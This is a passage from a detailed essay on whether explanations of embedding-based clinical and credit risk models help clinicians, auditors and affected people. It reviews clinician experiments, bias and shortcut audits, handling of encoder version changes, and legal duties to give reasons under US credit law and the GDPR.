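But this method only removes some features that a language model has judged irrelevant, so the risk model still lacks named inputs. Everything else passes through, including the part of the representation that the autoencoder failed to capture. The developers can say that the risk model no longer uses certain formatting marks, but not that it uses only medical facts. No clinician checked the labels, and all the notes came from one institution. Mu and Chen add that formatting can carry real clinical information. For instance,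 if a hospital's palliative care team used its own note template, suppressing the template would remove a sign that the patient was dying.

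## What clinicians can do with an explanation

An explanation can describe a model accurately, in terms a doctor understands, without improving any decision about a patient. A useful explanation helps clinicians follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment that scored clinicians on how well they did both. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, call this goal "appropriate trust".

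It is harder to tell when a risk score is wrong than when a diagnosis is wrong. The 74-year-old readmission patient has a predicted risk of 24 percent. That score would be wrong if one of her two admissions belonged to somebody else, or if patients like her returned twice as often as predicted. Her coming back would not be enough to make it wrong.

### Why more trust can make decisions worse

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, a doctor follows 75 percent of its correct predictions and 40 percent of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong prediction always leads to the right decision, and rejecting a correct one always leads to the wrong decision, the doctor decides correctly for 60 + 12 = 72 patients. With a convincing explanation, the doctor follows 90 percent of the correct predictions and 70 percent of the wrong ones. The total rises to 72 + 6 = 78,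 even though the doctor now catches only 6 of the model's 20 errors, down from 12.

In general, if $p$ is the share of predictions that are correct, and the doctor follows a share $c$ of the correct ones and $w$ of the wrong ones, the share of right decisions is

$$p\,c+(1-p)(1-w)$$

At a hospital where the same model is right only half the time, the explanation would lower this share from 67.5 to 60 percent. With these numbers, the explanation helps only where the model is right more than two thirds of the time. An experiment therefore has to include wrong predictions and measure $c$ and $w$ separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge, so an explanation that only made people trust the advice more would have counted as a success.

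Many studies don't measure decisions. Some measure trust or acceptance of advice, but an increase in either is an improvement only when the advice is right. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written by a language model from SHAP values increased their trust. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), clinicians accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values.

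Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not match their use of it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors who saw four kinds of explanation. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

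### A randomised test with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

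Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the participants were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

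| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat map improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. The heat maps may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not restore the accuracy lost to the model's bias.

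Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. To detect the bias from these maps, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, connect them with age, and conclude that the model was mostly responding to age. A chart of named features would have listed "age 80 or over", which might have made the bias easier to spot, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

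### Later experiments

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 experiments, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Most of the 45 experiments used images or video, and only two took place in real clinics.

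Recent imaging results are similarly mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

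There is less evidence on named features. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes two studies of British general practitioners using a cancer risk score. In the first, the score changed how inclined they were to refer the patient in 26 percent of cases, and the changed decisions were more consistent with guidelines. In the second, a chart of feature contributions did not improve trust or uptake.

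He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested explanations based on features such as blood glucose and earlier insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation.

| Measure | No AI | Dose alone | Dose with explanation |
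|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Showing explanations with the dose did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the dose alone. The small gain may partly reflect practice, because everyone saw the explanations last. In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones made by shuffling features and contributions. The benefit of AI assistance, which they scored by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. Clinicians evidently respond to the content of named explanations, so a wrong explanation can do harm even when the dose is reasonable.

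Even the explanations that this study treated as correct may misrepresent the model. Three specialists judged early versions against medical knowledge, and the researchers then added constraints that forced the explanations to agree with it. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The specialists considered that wrong, and the constrained version showed it raising the dose. The constraints changed the explanation but not the model that recommended the dose, so if the model had responded in the wrong direction, the original explanation was the accurate one. Similar constraints on explanations of the 1990s pneumonia model would have shown asthma as a danger while the model continued to treat it as protective.

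Doctors can also catch bad advice without using the explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated a mannequin with sepsis in a simulated ward. The researchers invented the AI's advice and made some of it unsafe by recommending extreme doses of fluid or of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. They looked more at the recommendations when these were unsafe, but there was no detectable increase in how much they looked at the explanations. Only 19 doctors had usable eye-tracking data, so the study could have missed a difference. Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without them.

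Human oversight, which some laws require, worked fairly well here because an experienced doctor can recognise an extreme dose. But a readmission risk of 33 percent instead of 24 would not look extreme to anyone, so the doctor would have to find the error in the inputs or the reasoning. That makes a readable explanation more important.

None of these experiments gave clinicians an explanation of a risk model with dense embeddings among its inputs, and Jackson and colleagues mention no such study. The results for named features should apply best to models that use facts extracted from notes. Highlighted sentences in a note are more like a heat map, because they show where the model responded but not what information it took from the passage. There is no direct evidence on charts of numbered dimensions, but a doctor cannot use "dimension 412" to tell a correct prediction from a wrong one, so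 any effect would probably be on the doctor's confidence.

A hospital could test this by randomly assigning doctors to see the predicted risk alone, the risk with the whole note's contribution to it, or the risk with highlighted sentences from the note. The test should include some predictions that are wrong for a known reason, such as a note filed under the wrong patient.

### Explanation or validation

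Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. Explanation methods approximate the model, and a doctor cannot tell for which patients the approximation fails. Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output. If it highlights part of a lung, the model may have detected pneumonia there or something irrelevant, and a doctor will tend to assume that the output was based on what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and her colleagues concluded that developers should instead test a model rigorously, where it was developed and elsewhere, to establish that it works.

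*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports a similar view, that clinicians care more about whether a source is accurate and well tested than about how it works. It adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Jabbour and colleagues' later results fit this argument well.

Explanations can expose errors that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted death in intensive care from a large number of unselected hospital variables. One strong predictor of imminent death turned out to be a visit from a priest. The model could perform well on other patients from the same hospital, because priests visit the dying there too, and then fail if visiting patterns changed. The asthma rule could have passed validation for the same reason. Developers who find a problem like this can remove the input or collect better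 data.

But in both examples, it was researchers studying a whole model who found the problem, not a doctor looking at one patient's explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object mainly to explanations of individual decisions, so both sides can be right.

Their argument is weaker when a patient contests a prediction. Validation measures how well a model does on average, so it cannot reveal a mistake in one patient's record. An explanation with named features can help someone find that mistake, even if nobody understands why the model weights the features as it does. Validation should therefore be the main basis for deciding whether to use a model, while explanations help people check the facts behind one prediction. A model that uses embeddings can be validated like any other, but nobody can check its numbered dimensions against a patient's record.

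### Narratives written from SHAP values

Some developers now use a language model to turn SHAP values into prose. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* for a model that predicts whether a patient with a mental health condition will return to the emergency department within 30 days. They used data from 42,464 visits to one US medical centre. The downstream model used boosted trees, and all its inputs had names. A language model had extracted some of these inputs, such as alcohol use and home environment, from free text.

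For each patient, the writing model received the ranked SHAP values, the patient's details, averages for all patients, and the cut-offs between low and high risk. It could write, for example, that the patient had made four visits in two months, compared with an average of 1.03, and that this contributed most to the high risk. A medical student and a graduate student checked 100 narratives against the records and the SHAP values. They found no errors in 99 of them, and the other gave a figure as 92 instead of 93.

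This is good evidence that a language model can restate SHAP values accurately, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the narratives improved clinicians' decisions. One reason for caution is that the risk model, at the chosen cut-off, caught only 34 percent of the patients who returned. Since 27 percent of all patients returned, about one in five of those it labelled low risk came back. For each of these patients, a fluent narrative could have accurately attributed the low score to the absence of strong risk factors, even though the prediction was wrong.

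A language model's narrative of the first risk model's output for the readmission patient might read: "Her risk is 24 percent. Two recent admissions contributed most, and a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL also raised it." Her doctor can check both facts in the chart and their contributions, 0.70 and 0.36, in the risk model. If the language model added that her failing kidneys were causing fluid to build up, the doctor could recognise this as medical commentary that did not come from the risk model.

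Now suppose the hospital adds the embedding of her note, and dimension 417 has a value of 0.62, an average of 0.12 and a weight of 0.12. It therefore raises her score by 0.12 × (0.62 − 0.12) = 0.06. A language model can correctly say that dimension 417 was above average and raised the risk, but that sentence is no more useful than the chart. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular clinicians mostly found SHAP excellent for a quick overview. When a prediction seemed uncertain, they also wanted to see how it would change if the patient's details were different. Dimension 417 doesn't help with the overview or the comparison, because no doctor knows what a high or low value means.

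The language model would have to invent a meaning for dimension 417 to describe it in clinical terms. If it also had the note, it would probably write that missed doses raised her risk. That sentence would pass a check against her record and against medical knowledge, because the note mentions missed doses and they are a sensible reason for readmission. But the SHAP values don't connect dimension 417 with her medicines, and they include no named contribution that the checkers could compare with the sentence. Without further tests, such as editing the note and encoding it again, an accurate narrative could report only the contribution of the note as a whole.

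## Auditing for bias, shortcuts and model changes

A hospital can measure how its model performs across patients even if it cannot say what dimension 417 of an embedding represents. Accountability through testing means showing how a system behaves on many patients under stated conditions and taking responsibility for the results, without having to explain each input. The validation that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend is one form of it. Testing matters more when inputs are unnamed, because reviewers have fewer other ways to find problems.

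### Protected attributes without a column

If a reviewer objects to a model's use of race, sex, insurance or hospital, a developer can delete that column from a set of named features but not from an embedding, which has no such column.

Deleting a column such as race does not fully remove bias, because other inputs can carry the same information. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals, then trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. The best models reached an AUROC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other, while 42 physicians could not identify race accurately from the same notes. In a simulation, models trained on notes with these words removed still reproduced biased treatment decisions.

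Most of these models used word counts, so the researchers could see which words predicted a patient's race. Mentions of sickle cell disease and asthma predicted that a patient was Black, and both conditions are more common in Black patients. Mentions of bruising and paleness predicted that a patient was white. Nurses should record these signs in everyone, so staff may be missing them on darker skin. An embedding of the same notes could contain the same information about race, but nobody could identify the words responsible from a list of weights.

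Images carry such information too. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting patients' insurance type from X-rays. The model focused on bone edges and joints, so it may have been estimating age.

Two recent studies tested whether demographic attributes can be predicted from medical image embeddings. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear probes on chest X-ray embeddings from three encoders. The probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00, age group with 0.78 to 0.90, and race with 0.68 to 0.78. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95 for predicting sex from the embeddings of five brain scan encoders, where guessing would give 0.5.

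For clinical text, how well race can be recovered from an embedding depends on how the developer forms it. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tried to recover recorded race from a language model's internal numbers for hospital discharge notes. With five equally common categories, guessing is right 20 percent of the time. A linear probe was right about 23 percent of the time using the last token's numbers, and about 32 percent using the average over all tokens. An auditor therefore has to test the exact embedding that the risk model receives.

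Embeddings do not always carry more demographic information than other inputs. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) describes a method that summarises a patient's record as text and embeds the summary. Signals of age and gender in these embeddings were generally weaker than, or the same as, those in ordinary numerical inputs.

### Testing whether the model uses them

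A successful probe does not prove that a risk model uses the attribute. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether embeddings encode an attribute and whether classifiers use it linearly. They subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, retrained the classifiers that detect ten findings on X-rays, and recorded how much AUROC fell. The table shows averages over six encoders.

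| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for it | AUROC lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes to predict from the embedding, but removing it reduced accuracy 12 times as much as removing race did. This makes sense because heart failure causes several of the findings. Retraining lets the classifier find substitutes for a removed attribute, so the original classifier may have used an attribute even if removing it reduces accuracy only slightly. AUROC can also miss a shift in one group's scores. Adding a little to the score of everyone in the group would barely change the overall AUROC but would push more of them over the alarm threshold.

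Error rates can reveal such a shift. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) fitted 117 logistic regressions to frozen chest X-ray embeddings, each with one threshold for all patients. Two hospitals recorded race, and within each, no model's AUROC differed significantly between race groups. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of X-rays without the finding that were flagged, differed much more. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at one hospital and 6 at the other, and the gap was significant in 107 and 54 models, respectively. An encoder with random weights gave the same pattern, so pretraining alone cannot explain it.

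A model can give more false alarms for one group than another without being faulty. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent risk have the outcome. Suppose a readmission model is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 100 patients and flags anyone with a risk above 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10 percent risk | 50 | 80 |
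| Patients with a 40 percent risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged among those who return | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Flagged among those who do not | 30 of 75 (40%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

Group A has more false alarms only because more of its members are at high risk. If patients in group B with a predicted risk of 40 percent returned 55 percent of the time, the model would underestimate their risk. An auditor therefore needs both error rates and calibration for each group. The hospital also has to keep race, sex and insurance in a separate table, even if the model never receives them, so that the auditor can form the groups.

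Chance also produces gaps, because the measured difference between the best and worst of four groups is almost always above zero, even if the model works equally well for all of them. At one hospital, Kim and colleagues found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between race groups. Lotfinia and colleagues, who studied that hospital and one other, found a median gap of 0.060 there and estimated that chance alone would produce 0.046. Much of Kim and colleagues' gap may therefore be noise, which would help explain why removing race from the embeddings hardly changed it (from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six encoders they tested). Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079.

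Removing attributes had more effect on error rates. Askari and Golnari erased the linear signals of age, race and sex together and measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom the model classifies as healthy. The gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one encoder, but only from 0.136 to 0.101 with another.

The erasure had side effects. With the first encoder, the model had missed slightly less disease in patients aged 80 and over than in the largest age group, but after the erasure it missed slightly more. AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. With the second encoder, a small neural network could still recover sex from the embedding after the erasure, with an AUROC of 0.994, so a developer could not truthfully say that the embedding contained no information about sex.

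Paired records give more direct evidence that a model uses an attribute. The auditor edits only that attribute in a record and compares the model's scores for the two versions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests language models this way. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that rate how urgently a child needs emergency care. The researchers added one phrase to each case, for example about race, insurance, language or housing, and told the models to ignore such facts. One model changed its rating in 16.02 percent of pairs before the researchers fine-tuned it for triage, and in 5.27 percent afterward.

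Those models produce one of five ratings, so a small influence often doesn't change the rating. A risk model that reads an embedding gives a continuous score, which almost any edit will change slightly, so the auditor needs to compare each result with the effect of an edit that shouldn't matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a similar audit, includes one that replaces a name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If that swap changes a patient's risk by half a percentage point on average, a similar change after replacing "female" with "male" is little evidence that the model is responding to gender.

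Comparing paired records tests only the effect of the auditor's edits. Even if changing "Black" to "white" leaves every score the same, the model may still respond to signs of race in the rest of the note, as the nurses' notes show.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. A note template that only the palliative care team uses can be a shortcut, and so can a sign that a patient has already received treatment.

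Chest tubes are an example of the latter. Doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so a model that recognises the tube will find patients already in treatment and may miss those who need it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, trained a linear classifier to detect pneumothorax from X-ray embeddings. Its scores distinguished patients with tubes from those without at an AUROC of 0.909. Using the true diagnosis in place of the scores would give only 0.886, so the classifier was probably responding to the tubes as well as to the lungs.

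Erasing the linear signal for tubes is one possible repair, but it lowered the AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731 because this kind of erasure forces the average score to be the same with and without a tube. In these data, about 88 percent of X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without. An ideal model that scores 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise would therefore have average scores of 0.88 and 0.11. To make them equal, the erasure could subtract 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube. A treated pneumothorax would then score 0.23, while an untreated one would still score 1.

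The tube would still affect the score, but in the opposite direction. He and colleagues prove that whenever the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, linear erasure across all patients cannot also hide the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. After erasure, they could still detect tubes within diagnosis groups with an AUROC of 0.771. Their own method, which removes the difference separately within each diagnosis, kept the pneumothorax AUROC at 0.865 but hid the tubes no better.

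Equipment leaves signatures too. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that encoders of tissue images still respond to which scanner made the image. A benchmark called PathoROB, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses, tests for this with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. As *HERO* (2026) explains, it looks at the images whose embeddings lie closest to a given one. It counts neighbours of the same biological class from another centre ($a$) and neighbours of another class from the same centre ($b$), and computes

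$$R=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If six of an image's nearest neighbors show the same thing but come from other hospitals, and two come from the same hospital but show something different, $R$ is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A low value means that the embeddings group images more by where they came from than by what they show. That is a warning about the encoder, but the hospital still has to test whether its own risk model is affected.

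Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to remove scanner signatures with a sparse autoencoder. They used 24,588 images of prostate tissue in six sets, which differed in how the laboratory had prepared or scanned the tissue. An encoder turned patches of each image into lists of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrote these as 3,840 sparse features. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell two scanners apart, then set to zero the features it relied on most to identify one of them. They trained a second linear classifier on the remaining features, using images from a single scanner, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

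| Input | AUROC, two known scanners | AUROC, four unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All sparse features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gain on unseen sets is small and uneven. In one of the four sets, removing 3,500 features gave an AUROC of 0.586, below the original embedding's 0.605. The best number of features to remove also differed between known and unseen sets, so a laboratory would need some images from a new setting to choose it. Removing 3,500 of 3,840 features also removes far more than a scanner signature. Predicting relapse after removing random features instead would show how much of the gain comes from using a smaller model. Witte and colleagues tested one encoder and one pair of scanners, so it is too early to treat the method as a general fix.

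### When the encoder changes

A model that passed every test can fail after its encoder is updated. In the earlier two-dimensional example, weights of 1 and 1 gave a patient at (3, 1) a score of 4. Suppose the supplier retrains the encoder and the axes happen to turn by 45 degrees, so that the same patient is now at (2.83, −1.41). The old weights give this patient a score of 1.41. The software reports no error because the table still has two columns with the same names.

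*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) documents such a change in embeddings of satellite images. The second version of TESSERA uses an encoder trained with a different method, and classifiers trained on the old embeddings can fail on the new ones. The researchers fitted converters between versions and tested them by running a fixed classifier on the converted embeddings, because measuring similarity between embeddings does not replace testing the classifier.

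Keeping the old version is not always possible. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a platform that typically has to retire old embeddings when it introduces new ones, because it lacks the capacity to run both. Models that use the embeddings then need retraining. The platform's engineers avoid some of this work by fitting a linear map from the new embeddings to the old, with no loss in their tests. Converters work less well when the encoders are very different. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) simulated a drastic change in a search system. Mixing old and new embeddings gave 21 percent of the recall that re-encoding everything would have given, and a converter raised this to 72 percent.

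A hospital can cause the same problem without changing the encoder. A new instruction before the text, a template that drops repeated codes, or a different pooling rule changes what each dimension contains. For example, Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of vector with the same length, but a probe recovered race much better from one than from the other.

A hospital can check for these changes in five steps:

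1. Pin the version. Record the exact encoder, instruction, text template, pooling rule and length limit, and block automatic updates.
2. Store the text that the encoder received and the embedding it returned for each prediction, with the same protection as the patient's notes.
3. Choose a reference set of perhaps 1,000 past records, encode it again every month and after any software change, and compare the results with the stored embeddings. Differences larger than rounding error mean that something has changed.
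4. If the hospital adopts the new version, encode the training records again and refit the downstream model. Never mix embeddings from two versions in one model.
5. Validate the new model on recent patients, repeating the tests of calibration, subgroup errors and paired records. Count how many patients cross the threshold for action in each direction.

The last count matters because two versions of a model can have the same AUROC but predict different risks for the same patient. Suppose the hospital calls everyone with a predicted readmission risk above 30 percent. If an update lowers the 74-year-old patient's predicted risk from 33 to 27 percent, she no longer gets a call, although nothing about her has changed.

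Some suppliers make the first step difficult. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examined an encoder whose weights were not public. Users could only send images to a programming interface and receive features back. A hospital using such an encoder can still encode its reference set again, but it depends on the supplier to keep the old version running, so its contract should set a notice period for withdrawing that version.

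### One patient's score

If the readmission model passes all these tests, the hospital can state how accurate the model is for recent patients, how its errors differ between groups, and how much the predicted risk changes when a note contains "uninsured" instead of "insured". These facts about the system hold whether or not anyone can interpret dimension 417 of the embedding.

These audits do not show why the 74-year-old patient scored 33 percent. The hospital can test a suspected reason, such as her missed doses, by editing her note, but it cannot do this for clues that nobody has noticed, like the clues to race in the nurses' notes.

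## Legal duties to explain and oversee decisions

If the 74-year-old patient asks why her risk is 33 percent, it is possible that nobody has a legal duty to tell her. That depends on where she lives, what the hospital does with the score and who makes the decision. The laws that bear on risk models create four separate duties:

- telling an affected person why a decision went against them
- letting a professional check the basis of a piece of advice
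- documenting the system for buyers and regulators
- answering for harm

None of the laws discussed here bans embeddings. An organization that uses them can meet a duty to provide evidence about the whole system roughly as well as it could with any other model, but it will find it much harder to meet a duty to give the reason for a single decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law imposes the most demanding duty to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

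The commentary also describes a way to choose the reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, an applicant's values $x_i$ and borderline averages $\mu_i$, the shortfall is

$$w_i(\mu_i-x_i)$$

This is the Shapley value of a linear model with its sign reversed and borderline applicants as the reference.

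Suppose a lender scores applicants using two named features and an embedding of three months of bank transactions, and approves those who score zero or more. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Applicant's points | Borderline average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Debt payments | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Embedding of transactions | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
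| Total | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The lender can apply the same formula to each dimension of the embedding. If dimension 417 has a shortfall of 0.12, which is larger than the shortfall for income, the lender might consider writing "dimension 417" in the refusal letter. One argument for this is that the commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even when an applicant may not see its relevance, and gives "age of automobile" as an example.

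An applicant who is refused credit because of the age of their car can check the age, dispute it or buy a newer car. "Dimension 417" does not describe any fact about the applicant, and it depends on the embedding's arbitrary axes. If two lenders' models differed only by a rotation of the embedding, they would give the same scores and refuse the same people, but their letters would name different dimensions. It is hard to see how such a letter could state a specific reason.

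"Your bank transactions" truthfully describes the whole embedding, but it covers everything the applicant bought in three months. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this kind of vagueness in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders could not pick the nearest item from a sample form if it did not match the real reason, and warned that "purchasing history" would probably be too general for a decision based on someone's spending.

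The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a batch of 67 documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The bureau does not question any of the documents' conclusions in the notice, as NCLC, a consumer law centre, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation*.

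The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The words "specific" and "principal" are in the regulation itself. A lender can now argue that "bank transactions" is specific enough without contradicting current CFPB guidance, but it still has to persuade a court that this satisfies the regulation.

Field masking might give a better reason. Suppose the applicant paid four overdraft fees. When the lender deletes them from the text, the embedding's points rise by 0.17, from −0.60 to −0.43. This compares the applicant with someone who paid no overdraft fees, whereas the commentary's method uses borderline applicants, some of whom also paid fees. Under the commentary, lenders may use other methods if they give substantially similar results, so the lender should make the same deletion for borderline applicants. If that raises their scores by 0.05 on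 average, the applicant's shortfall from overdraft fees is 0.12. This is still the largest single item, so the lender can write "overdraft fees in the past three months" in the letter.

As with patients' records, the lender has to test with the encoder version it used for the decision. It also has to compare the effect of each deletion with the effect of deleting transactions that should not matter, and to delete related items, such as fees and low balances, both separately and together.

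Masking will sometimes fail to produce a reason, because the embedding's shortfall may come from hundreds of transactions with tiny effects, none of which is a principal reason. If deleting transfers to relatives abroad has the largest effect, the lender has found a possible proxy for national origin, and the Act forbids discrimination on that basis. In either case, the lender would do better to replace the embedding with named features, such as the number of overdraft fees.

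### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers hospitals as well as lenders. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

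A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the agency showed her indicated very good credit standing, which could hardly explain a refusal. An expert the court appointed proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

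The CJEU required less than the expert's list in some ways and more in others. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain even a complex procedure. For profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

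Under this reasoning, the hospital could not explain the readmission model's prediction by giving the patient 768 weights and dimension values, but it could say, "If your note had not mentioned missed doses, your risk would have been 29 percent instead of 33." The hospital can produce that statement by editing the note and encoding it again, without knowing what any dimension means. The CJEU referred to variations in a person's data, so an edited record fits its wording better than a list of contributions.

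The words "actually applied" also rule out some substitutes. A hospital would not comply by training a simple model on the same named columns and explaining that one, because two models trained on the same data can rank its columns quite differently, as Chaudhary and colleagues found. It also would not comply by offering a fluent narrative that links dimension 417 to missed doses without testing the link.

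A supplier may object that its encoder is a trade secret. The CJEU held that the company must then give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. A national law that generally denies access when a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. Explanations based on edited records may make this conflict easier to avoid for embeddings, because they show how one patient's score changes, which reveals very little about an encoder with billions of weights.

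Article 15 separately entitles the patient to a copy of her personal data so that she can check it. The embedding of her note is probably personal data, since it is computed from her record and software can sometimes recover text from it. But a copy of the embedding would not help her find a mistake. If her record contains another patient's note, she has to see the note itself, have the hospital correct the record, and ask for a new score.

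### When the European rights apply

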